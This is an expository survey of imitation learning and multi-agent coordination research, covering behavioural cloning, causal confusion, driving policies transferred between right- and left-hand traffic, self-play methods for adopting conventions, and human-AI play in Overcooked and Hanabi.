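The result has three main conditions. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy. It must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. The expert must be deterministic, meaning that she always does the same thing in the same situation. If her choices are partly random, the number of trips needed can grow with T² in the worst case, even if the learner can ask her questions.

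Human drivers probably break the last condition, because different drivers, or the same driver on different days, may either stop or speed up at a yellow light. They may also break the first, because a driver can respond to a nod or a siren that no sensor recorded. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice, and that asking an expert sometimes helps, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

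*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the situations an expert has to label instead of whole trips, and finds that querying the expert interactively takes fewer labels than cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) raises a more serious difficulty for cars. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a clone almost never matches the expert exactly, and the argument about trips without any disagreement no longer applies. The paper proves that a simple, smooth clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system tends to settle after a disturbance.

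Their proof leaves several ways to avoid the problem. The policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time ("action chunking"), or choose randomly among several distinct options, as diffusion policies do. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both chunking and more varied data. Careful drivers who all keep to the middle of the lane provide very little of that variety.

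### Braking because the brake light is on

A network trained to imitate drivers can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian in the road.

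Testing the network on held-out recordings can't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking go together in those recordings as well. de Haan and colleagues reproduce a striking example from an earlier study, in which researchers trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network also received the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
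| **Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity)** | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| **Distance driven** | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| **Interventions** | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| **Collisions** | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that predicted the demonstrators' actions more accurately was worse at driving. Past positions contain useful information, but they also show what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. De Haan and colleagues got a similar result in Atari games by adding a symbol for the previous action to the screen. In Pong, the network trained with the symbol on screen predicted the expert's moves more accurately but scored fewer points.

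Their remedy is to experiment. They train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. They then let some of these policies act and keep the causes that lead to high scores, or ask an expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. They report that asking the expert in this way takes far fewer questions than DAgger. DAgger's questions can also expose the mistake, since the expert will say "brake" when the pedestrian is there and the light is off.

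*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) tries to stop policies from repeating the previous action, using only recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem. It uses records of where people looked to train the network to focus on the parts of the scene that mattered to them.

Driving conventions create the same kind of ambiguity as corridor conventions. Where everyone drives on the right, "keep the kerb on my right" and "follow the direction of the lane" lead to the same steering on an ordinary two-way street, but only the second rule still works in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

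### Waymo's test on difficult scenes

In 2022, researchers at Waymo and Google tested whether a little trial and error could fix the weaknesses of cloning (Lu, Fu and colleagues, *Imitation Is Not Enough*). They used more than 100,000 miles of driving from a fleet in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, with 6.4 million for training. Models and datasets have changed since then, but the experiment compares imitation and reward unusually clearly.

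The policy was trained on a weighted sum of two objectives. The first was to assign a high probability to the recorded driver's actions, and the second was to increase a reward through practice in simulation. The reward consisted only of penalties, which began when the car came within a metre of another object or the edge of the road. Imitation would guide the policy in situations with plentiful recordings, and the penalties would guide it in rare ones.

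To find those rare situations, Lu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which segments would lead an existing planner into a collision or a near miss. They then compared the combined method with cloning, with reinforcement learning alone, and with MGAIL, a method that practises in simulation until its behaviour resembles the recorded driving. All four trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure means that the car hit something or left the road:

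| | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress along the route, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloning** | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| **MGAIL** | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| **Reinforcement learning alone** | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| **Combined method** | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed less than half as often as cloning and 38% less often than MGAIL. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better than the combined method. The combined method covered less of the route, which gave it fewer chances to hit something, so some of its advantage may come from caution. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

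They also sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of MGAIL by cause. The combined method clipped other objects less often (8 cases against 16), but 7 of its failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, compared with none of MGAIL's. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because the penalties didn't cover lanes, traffic lights or right of way. The policy could learn those only by imitation, and the penalties could pull it away from what it had learned.

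In 15 more of the combined method's failures, another car drove into the one it controlled, compared with 6 for MGAIL. The other cars followed recorded paths and couldn't brake in response, like the played-back pedestrians in many robot tests. Every segment came from San Francisco, so the experiment tested unusual situations under familiar conventions.

### Moving to the other side of the road

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether a driving policy carries over from right-hand to left-hand traffic, in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They trained a policy to imitate drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston, then tested it in a simulator on 800 scenes from Singapore. The same policy drove every moving car in a scene. They measured how often the cars reached their goals and how closely they moved like Singapore's drivers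 ("realism").

| | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloned from Boston drivers** | 42% | 0.68 |
| **The same clone on a mirror image of Singapore's map** | 44% | 0.68 |
| **Cloned from Singapore drivers** | 55% | 0.70 |
| **Boston clone after self-play on Singapore's map** | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| **Recorded human driving, converted to the simulator's actions** | 88% | 0.81 |

The clone trained in Boston reached its goal in 56% of scenes there, about 14 percentage points more than in Singapore. Mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic drives on the right recovered less than 2 of those points. Similarly, a clone trained in Singapore succeeded in 37% of Boston scenes and 38% of mirrored ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that differences in road shapes, junctions, lane widths and traffic density matter more than the driving side.

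That seems right for these clones. But 3,200 nine-second scenes add up to only eight hours of traffic, and the clones drove poorly even in the cities they were trained on. Most of the Boston clone's failures in Singapore involved leaving the road or running out of time, and collisions played a part in only 3.9% of scenes. A better driver might lose more from the change of side, because it would fail less often for other reasons. The starting positions and goals also partly indicate which side to drive on, since a car that starts in the left lane with a goal further along it doesn't have to choose a side from scratch.

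The convention can still cause a serious crash. In one Boston scene where the Singapore clone controlled four cars, one drifted left into the oncoming lane and collided head-on with another after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four had collided and none had reached its goal.

Wang and colleagues fixed most of these failures without any recordings of local drivers. Their method, NOMAD, takes the clone from the old city and trains copies of it together on a map of the new one, with roughly the right speed limits and traffic density. Each car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the policy from moving away from actions to which the original clone gave high probability, which keeps its driving style fairly human. Self-play from scratch on the same map reached 99% success, but its realism levelled off at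 0.65 to 0.70.

NOMAD avoids the wrong-side problem that Lerer and Peysakhovich described for self-play, because its map includes the direction of traffic in Singapore. The cars start in lanes on the left side of the road and have to reach goals further along them, so the program doesn't have to discover the convention from behaviour.

The same explanation probably applies to *TerraZero* (2026), which trains policies by self-play without human demonstrations. In Singapore, a policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training also included Singapore. *TerraZero* concludes that the first policy had learned to follow the lanes on the map instead of keeping right. This is good evidence that training on right-hand roads doesn't have to produce a fixed habit of keeping right.

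Wang and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. They trained the Boston clone further by self-play in Boston and then tested it in Singapore, where it did far worse than the policy that had practised on Singapore's map. *TerraZero* used several US cities and no clone, so either the variety of roads or the absence of copied habits could explain the difference.

### Company reports from Britain, the United States and Germany

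Wayve, a London company, trains one large model to drive real cars in many countries. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, Wayve reported that the model performed worse at first when the company took it from Britain to the United States without any US training data. Performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of US driving data, and fortyfold after another 400 hours. Wayve collected all 500 hours in eight weeks.

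Wayve said the car then did as well as it had in Britain, according to UKTN (2025), while ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes its performance as approaching the British level. These are Wayve's own results, and no outside group appears to have checked them. The significance of a fortyfold improvement also depends heavily on the starting point. A car that needed help once a mile would now need it once every 40 miles, a large gain but still far from driving alone.

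Wayve then tested the model in Germany, where ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that early results were three times as good as the first results in the United States. The company credits more varied training data. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that Germans, like Americans, drive on the right, and the model had by then been trained on American roads. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test in another country where people drive on the left, or a model trained on equally varied data from such countries only.

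Wayve (2025) has since claimed that one model can scale across continents and "driving cultures." The 500-hour result cannot establish this, because those 500 hours were demonstrations of the local culture. Other companies also collect local data before they launch. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo, which announced in April 2025 that it would begin gathering data in Tokyo with human drivers.

### Written law and unwritten custom

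Driving on the left in Singapore is a convention, but it is also the law, and road markings and maps reflect it, so a program can look it up. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier system called LLaDA uses a language model to interpret the local traffic code and correct the car's plan where it breaks a rule. LLaDA can determine whether a car arriving in the United States may turn right at a red light. Wayve says its own model learned this from data, among other local rules.

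Traffic law leaves many other decisions open. It may require a car turning left across oncoming traffic to give way, without specifying how small a gap an ordinary local driver would accept. It may specify who has priority where two lanes merge, but not whether drivers usually let each other in or how they show that they are about to. Wayve's list of things learned in the United States also includes freeway merging and unprotected left turns, which both depend on law and custom. A single performance figure can't show how well the car has learned the law and how well it has learned the custom.

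Merging and yielding also caused problems in Wang and colleagues' simulator. When their policy drove one car among recordings of real Singapore traffic, it reached its goal less often than it had among copies of itself. They suggest that the policy had learned to merge and yield in a way that depended on other cars giving way in return, which the recorded cars didn't do. This could be a failure to learn local custom, or it could be an effect of using recordings, since a live driver in Singapore might well have made room.

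They also mixed policies from five separate training runs, to check whether each run had developed habits that worked only with copies of the same policy. None had. For one typical version, the success rate was 92.7% both among copies and among policies from different runs. But all five runs began with human driving from Boston, and the training penalised departures from it, so the policies could have worked together because they had all learned to merge the way people do in Boston.

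Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map alone doesn't capture local driving culture. Adding the 3,200 scenes of human driving in Singapore to the training gave only a modest improvement over NOMAD. Local customs might make little difference over nine seconds, or the scores might miss much of the difference. The realism score includes speeds, distances and collisions, so a change in yielding could affect it, but it doesn't directly assess horns, signals or hand waves.

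Lane-changing habits learned on one road carry over imperfectly to another, even within one country where the law is broadly similar. *NOVA* (2026) fitted a formula for lane changes to drivers on one US freeway and tested it on new drivers on another. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to moving left, moving right and staying put, was 74.2% when fitted on I-80 and tested on US-101. In the other direction it was 66.9%, and the formula correctly classified only 49.2% of moves to the right. A random guess would have a balanced accuracy of 33%. *NOVA* attributes the difference between the two directions to the layout of the lanes.

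*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) tested a change in yielding customs more directly, from the pedestrian's side. Its simulated pedestrians moved to an environment with fewer, slower cars and drivers who gave way more often. They had few collisions even before further training, which then adapted them to the new traffic. But a pedestrian who expects no driver to stop will be safe among drivers who do, and may just wait at the kerb longer than the locals. Moving pedestrians to a place where drivers give way less often would be a harder test, because stepping out in front of an approaching car is safe only where drivers stop.

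## Agents that join an existing convention in simple coordination games

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed observationally augmented self-play (OSP) in 2019 to keep self-play from settling on a convention that doesn't match that of the group a program is about to join. OSP adds a small amount of behavioural cloning to self-play, so that a few observations of the group steer the program towards the group's convention. They tested OSP in three small computer games, where one can count exactly how many observations a program needs.

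### Several equilibria and a few observations

The formal setting is a *Markov game*, which extends the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning to several players. At each step, every player chooses an action based on what it can observe, and the next state and each player's reward depend on everyone's actions. A convention is one of several equilibria of the game. Two conventions are *incompatible* if combining one player's policy from the first with the other players' policies from the second doesn't give an equilibrium. For example, driving on the left is incompatible with driving on the right.

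The learner has a simulator of the game, including its rewards, and a small dataset of state-action pairs from the group, which has already settled on its policies. The learner has to find a *best response*, a policy that earns as much reward as possible given how the others behave.

The observations alone are rarely enough to identify a best response, because the group could be doing anything in the unrecorded situations. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore assume that the group is at an equilibrium, which rules out most possibilities. If there are 50 situations on a road, with two choices in each, there are 2⁵⁰ possible policies, about a thousand trillion. If only two of them are equilibria, a single well-chosen observation can distinguish them.

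In a very small game, the program could list all the equilibria and pick the one that makes the observations most probable. This quickly becomes impractical as games get larger, so OSP instead uses the observations to influence ordinary training.

### How self-play picks a side

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. As with the two walkers in the corridor, each driver gets 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise.

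If the other car keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p, so keeping left is better when p is above 50%.

Suppose two copies of a program start training with a 40% chance of keeping left. Each scores 0.4 on average by keeping left and 0.6 by keeping right, so both shift towards the right. This raises the average score for keeping right further, and they end up keeping right every time. If they had started at 60%, they would have ended up keeping left. Both outcomes get a perfect score in training, but a program that has learned to keep right scores 0 in a country where everyone keeps left.

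A convention's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which training leads to that convention. In this example, the basin of the left-hand convention is every starting probability above 50%.

### The combined objective

OSP adds a reward for agreeing with the observations. Each player i adjusts its policy πᵢ to increase

game reward + λ × Σ log πᵢ(observed action | observed state)

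where the sum runs over the observations of player i's role, and λ sets how much they count. The sum is the log-likelihood of the observed actions, so this part of the objective is ordinary behavioural cloning.

Suppose the program has seen one local driver keep left, and λ is 0.1. If each copy treats the other's behaviour as fixed, a small increase in p changes the game reward at a rate of 2p − 1 and the observation term at a rate of λ/p. At p = 0.4, these rates are −0.2 and +0.25. Their sum is positive, so both copies now move towards keeping left.

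| Starting chance of keeping left | Final chance with self-play alone | Final chance with one observation, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 100% | 100% |
| **40%** | 0% | 100% |
| **30%** | 0% | 14% |

A program now reaches the left-hand convention if it starts out keeping left more than about 36% of the time, instead of 50%. A program that starts at 30% ends up keeping left 14% of the time, which fits neither convention. The extra term creates a stable point at 14% that the real game doesn't have. If λ is above 0.125, this point disappears and every program ends up at the left-hand convention, wherever it starts.

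Lerer and Peysakhovich recognise that a constant λ can create false equilibria, and suggest reducing it towards zero during training. In the example, this would remove the 14% solution, but the program would then move to 0% and keep right. In their experiments they kept λ at 1, and the resulting policies still fitted the group's convention.

### When observations enlarge the basin

Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a theorem about a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. The observations change only the starting policy, replacing its action in each observed state with the observed one. The players then learn freely.

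They did not enforce the observed actions throughout because doing so can leave players stuck on different choices. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria. If the program forces one player always to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them gains by switching.

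The theorem requires *Markov strategic complements*, which means that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response also moves closer to it or stays the same. Roughly, a player gains more from following the convention when its partner follows it more consistently. One policy is closer to a convention than another if, in every state, it takes either the same action as the other policy or the action the convention prescribes.

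If this holds, and the alternating best responses always converge, then observations of a convention never shrink its basin of attraction. In at least one state, an observation makes the basin larger.

The proof of the first part starts with a policy from which repeated best responses lead to the convention. Replacing some of the policy's actions with the convention's actions brings it closer to the convention. By the condition, the partner's best response is then at least as close as it would have been, and so is each later response. The original sequence of responses reached the convention, so the new one must too.

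To show the second part, we can start with a policy that training would lead to something other than the convention, and change it to match the convention one state at a time. The policy ends up identical to the convention, so one of these changes must have moved it into the convention's basin of attraction. Observing that state would have turned a failed training run into a successful one. Other observations may be useless. For example, a car waiting at a red light looks much the same under either convention.

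The condition can fail when following a convention only partly is worse than not following it at all. Suppose drivers can also pull over, and a partner who used to keep right everywhere now keeps left on straight roads but still keeps right on bends. The safest response might be to pull over everywhere, which belongs to neither convention, even though the partner has moved closer to the left-hand convention.

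The theorem is a reason to expect OSP to work, but it doesn't directly cover the experiments. Their agents were neural networks that learned in small steps, and one of the games had ten players.

### Traffic, a private language and a stag

In the traffic game, ten agents moved around a grid and could see only nearby agents and the direction of their own goal. Each agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal, then received a new goal. It lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 20 separate groups for 800,000 episodes each. They had to introduce the collision penalty gradually because otherwise the agents could learn never to move. Some groups learned to drive on the left and the others on the right. Agents did well within their own group and worse among agents with the opposite convention.

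They then trained new agents with OSP and put each one among nine agents from an established group. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to guide the newcomer to the right convention. Cloning from the same 20 observations produced a poor driver. This makes sense because OSP needed the observations only to show which side of the road to drive on, while the newcomer could learn to steer, avoid walls and reach goals in the simulator.

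The second game had a speaker, who knew which of three coloured landmarks was the target, and a listener, who had to go there. Both earned more the closer the listener was to the target. The speaker could send any of 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start. If each landmark gets its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Pairs that trained separately usually had different codes, so a speaker from one pair and a listener from another did badly together.

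Here, the value of practice depended on the role. Cloning was enough to train a new speaker, which only has to learn one symbol for each of three landmarks. It failed badly for a new listener, even with hundreds of observations, because a listener has to learn how to move as well as what the symbols mean. OSP trained good listeners from relatively few observations.

The third game was a version of the Stag Hunt, in which players choose between a safe reward and a larger one that requires cooperation. Two agents moved around an 8-by-8 grid. Each earned 1 point for stepping on a plant, or 5 points if both stepped on a stag at the same moment. An agent that reached the stag alone earned nothing. In a single choice between the two, hunting would earn more on average if the partner turned up more than 20% of the time. But untrained agents rarely reach the stag together, so early in training they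 learn that plants earn them more.

No run of ordinary self-play led to joint hunting. To create partners that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in an altered game where plants were worth nothing and reaching the stag alone earned 0.1. They then used observations of these hunters to train new agents in the original game. With a moderate number of observations, OSP agents often learned to hunt and earned more than agents that trained together without observations. Cloning alone again did poorly.

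In traffic, left and right are equally good, so the observations only need to show which one is in use. In the Stag Hunt, the observations led the program to a better equilibrium that it would almost never have found by practising. This could matter for human customs that are beneficial only once several people follow them, because a program that explores by itself would probably stop trying them early.

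### Actions without their circumstances

OSP requires data on the situation that prompted each observed action. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, point out that this can be hard to record. For English drivers, the situation could include everything from the view in the mirror to the driver's mental workload. A French visitor, however, can work out which side to drive on just by noticing that the cars stay on the left.

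Adversarial self-play (ASP) adds a collection of the group's actions, recorded without their situations. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish these actions from the program's, while the program learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the group's. Training therefore combines game reward, a few complete observations, and pressure to choose each action about as often as the group does.

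This pressure can rule out many policies. With ten equally common situations and a choice of left or right in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. Only 10 of these have the right proportions if the group goes left in nine situations, compared with 252 if it goes left in five. ASP therefore helps most when a group's actions are concentrated on a few options.

In the speaker's game, a list of messages would show which three symbols the group uses, cutting the 6,840 possible codes to 6. If the three landmarks are equally common, the frequencies can't show which symbol goes with which landmark. Two complete observations of different landmarks would identify the code, since the third pairing follows by elimination. Tucker and colleagues report that ASP matched existing conventions better than earlier methods with as few as two complete observations, in tests that included a speaker directing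 another agent and a three-agent coordination game.

ASP can do worse with unrepresentative recordings than with no recordings. If the recordings contain only one action, the discriminator pushes the program to take that action everywhere, even where a different action would get a higher reward.

### Known rules and settled partners

Every partner in the three OSP experiments was a program that had trained in the same game as the newcomer. Such programs are more consistent than people, and they optimize exactly the reward function available to the newcomer. Tests with human partners came later, in games such as Overcooked and Diplomacy.

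The assumption that the group is at an equilibrium is also easier to satisfy with trained programs than with people. If four people in five keep left and the fifth keeps right, observing the fifth person would push OSP towards a convention that most of the group doesn't follow. People may also stick to a habit that is no longer a best response to anything, which a method that considers only equilibria would have trouble representing.

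OSP also needs the rules and rewards of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich chose these for the traffic game, including the 5-point penalty for a collision. Nobody has such a list for a real street, so designers would have to decide how heavily to penalise an awkward pause or an annoyed pedestrian. If they got this wrong, the program could learn an equilibrium of a different game through self-play.

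Lerer and Peysakhovich test transfer to a new convention and state clearly how much evidence the newcomer had. But the newcomer learned the convention during training, in the same game and with the same kinds of goals. An agent that had learned to drive on the left would have to train again before joining a group that drives on the right. As a possible extension, they suggest adjusting the policy after the agent meets its partners.

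### What imitation misses when somebody deviates

A separate line of theory concerns what a program can learn from demonstrations when several agents interact and the rewards are unknown. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a navigation app that learns from the recommendations of an earlier version. If every driver obeys, the new app only has to do as well for each driver as the old one did. The *value gap* is the most that any driver loses by the change.

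Drivers can also ignore the app. The app's *regret* is the most any one driver could gain by departing from its recommendations while everyone else follows them. The *regret gap* is the new app's regret minus the old app's.

Tang and colleagues proved that the new app can produce every situation and recommendation exactly as often as the old one and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose the old app always sends everyone along the main road. If one driver takes a side street instead, the other drivers may end up in a situation that never appears in the recordings. The old app would have given them sensible advice, but the new app had no examples of it to learn from, and what it recommends instead could make the detour worthwhile for the driver who took it.

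For a single learner, practising in a simulator can prevent small errors from building up. Tang and colleagues show that practice alone doesn't solve the regret problem, because it can't reveal what the expert would have done after a deviation. One solution is to have demonstrations of every situation. This bounds the regret gap of cloning, but the bound is inversely proportional to how often the rarest situation occurs. Their MALICE algorithm removes this factor by giving more weight to the situations that deviations would lead to. In BLADES, their multi-agent version of DAgger, the expert instead specifies what to do after each possible deviation.

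Both algorithms must go through every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) avoided this and made the first estimates of how much expert data is needed to learn an equilibrium. They focused on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a best response to the expert can lead to states that the demonstrations never reach, then in some games no method can learn an equilibrium from a fixed dataset, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

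*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-state game in which the difficulty arises even though the demonstrations cover every sensible deviation. Player 2 decides whether the game moves to a safe state, where nobody scores, or to a contest that a skilled Player 1 wins on average. Expert players never enter the contest, because Player 2 would lose, so a program that learns Player 1's role from their games has no examples of how to play there. An opponent who would lose to the expert can enter the contest and exploit the program's poor play.

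The same work shows that no method that learns from a fixed dataset can have a fundamentally better dependence on the desired accuracy than cloning. Asking the expert questions removes the problem, and the paper's MAIL-WARM algorithm greatly reduces how many questions are needed. Halving the remaining error takes about 4 times as many questions, while the best earlier guarantee required about 256 times as many.

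A program can sometimes manage without a demonstration of a state if it can recognise that the state resembles others. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, trained cloned policies for a two-player race on a 3-by-3 grid. With two ways of describing the states, the clones fitted the demonstrations perfectly but remained exploitable. With features from a simple neural network, the exploitable gap fell to zero. Good features are hard to find in advance, so they also developed a method that explores and asks an expert about the situations it meets. In Connect4, where the first player can force a win, they compared it with cloning by playing first against opponents of different strengths:

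| Opponent | Wins with cloning | Wins with exploration and questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained to exploit the policy** | 0% | 21% |
| **Solver, noise level 1** | 0% | 32% |
| **Solver, noise level 3** | 21% | 81% |
| **Solver, noise level 5** | 54% | 97% |

Most people in a corridor aren't trying to exploit a robot, so these worst cases are less worrying for everyday conventions than for competitive games. If the group keeps to its convention, a small value gap may be enough for a newcomer. But a partner's mistake can also create a situation that no demonstration covers. OSP has an advantage here because it has access to the rewards and can practise in such situations, although it may still predict its partners' responses incorrectly.

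The difficulty also arises in cooperative games. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) describes a game in which two players always receive the same reward. The learned pair visits each of three states as often as the expert pair does, but takes different actions there. The experts earn an average of 2/3 per step, while the learned pair loses 1. A robot that only reproduced how often people occupy each part of a corridor could make the same kind of mistake.

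Bergerault and colleagues also prove that accurate cloning leads to a near-equilibrium if each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the other players do. Conventions don't satisfy this condition, because keeping left is a good idea only if others do. A weaker version of the guarantee requires only that small changes in the others' behaviour don't change the best response much. The two cars on the narrow road meet this requirement, because keeping left is still the best response if the local drivers keep left 95% of the time instead of always.

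## Playing Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy with people

Researchers have tested learning agents with people, or with models of people, in Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy. Unlike the trained programs in the traffic game and the Stag Hunt, human players differ in skill, make mistakes and change their habits as they play. But the rules and scoring are fixed, so a researcher can train an agent by self-play, pair it with a person, and measure how many points the team loses.

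### The games and their conventions

Overcooked is a video game about cooks sharing a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple version for research, which later work has used widely, including in an experiment on altruism. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, they block each other unless both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, which is the corridor problem in a loop. Players also have to settle who fetches the onions and which pot to fill first.

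Hanabi is a cooperative card game. The team lays out the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and each player can see everybody's hand except their own. Players can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or one number in somebody's hand. A hint is much more useful if the players share a convention about what else it means. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that an early competition program used the convention that hinted cards are playable. Agents that train together can settle on stranger conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to show that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would understand straight away.

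In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map, and all move at the same time. A player can support a neighbour's attack and later attack that same neighbour. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to judge from the moves on the board who wants an alliance.

Self-play has produced very strong Go players, but in Go a mistake by one player can only help the other player. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show why cooperation is different. In the competitive tree, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it picks the branch that would earn 8 points if the human chose well, and it gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

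### Practising with a clone

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked in five kitchens and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split the games into two halves and trained a behavioural clone on each. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with one clone as its partner, and tested it with the other clone in place of a person. In most kitchens the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone, because an agent that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work.

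For comparison, they trained some agents purely by self-play and others in a population of three. Both scored very well with partners like themselves. With the human stand-in, these agents struggled to score as well as even a plain clone, while the agent trained with a clone scored much better.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about as high as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

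The differences were smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out how to get good results from the self-play agents, which the stand-in couldn't do. They also excluded 41 games. Some of these were stopped early, and in many the person mainly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

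The agents' behaviour helps to explain the scores. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction of travel for each part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave up. The agent trained with a clone also sometimes kept to its own route, such as when taking a plate to a pot by the shorter path, but it usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

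Carroll and colleagues observed that people had no fixed preference for either direction in the ring. So the demonstrations didn't contain a convention for the agent to copy. What they did contain was evidence that a partner might come from either side. (Observationally augmented self-play, by contrast, assumes that the group has already settled on an equilibrium.)

This leaves open another explanation, which Carroll and colleagues raise. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that practises with a clone meets a wider range of situations, and perhaps any erratic partner would have worked as well. They thought this unlikely, partly because the agents from the population had the same trouble with people, but a population of three offers little variety.

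### Variety instead of demonstrations

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tested whether a large and varied set of artificial partners could replace the clone. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, differing only in their random starting points. It saves a copy of each agent before training, when the agent earns half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies, which no longer change. The copies vary because separate training runs can settle on different conventions and because the early versions act like beginners.

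The early versions turned out to matter a great deal. Strouse and colleagues compared the full method with one that used only the 32 finished agents, and counted the soups delivered in 540 steps:

| Test partner | Trained with early and finished versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| **Clone of human players** | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| **New self-play agents of mixed skill** | 11.2 | 6.9 |
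| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The 32 finished agents already included whatever different conventions the training runs had produced. Adding weaker versions of the same agents still more than doubled the score with the human clone, so much of the benefit must come from practice with partners who play badly.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. People delivered significantly more soups with the new agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population of 32, or with a human clone (p < 0.001 in each case). They also preferred the new agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with a human clone (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved. The new agent also divided its work between two pots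 about as evenly as people do, although it hadn't trained on any human games.

This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate with people in these kitchens without training on demonstrations, but weaker evidence that demonstrations have nothing to add. The rival agent trained with one human clone, built from less data than Carroll and colleagues used, while the winner trained with 96 partners. An agent trained with a population of different human clones would have been a fairer comparison. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

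The researchers also used human data to decide how many agents to train, by measuring how well the result played with a clone of human players. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with four agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. Without human games, they would have needed another way to tell when the population was varied enough.

### Conventions that don't fit together

Separate training runs may all settle on the same convention. A designer could reward agents for acting differently from one another. But two cooks who divide the work the same way would then count as different if they took different routes to the onions, even though either could replace the other without any loss.

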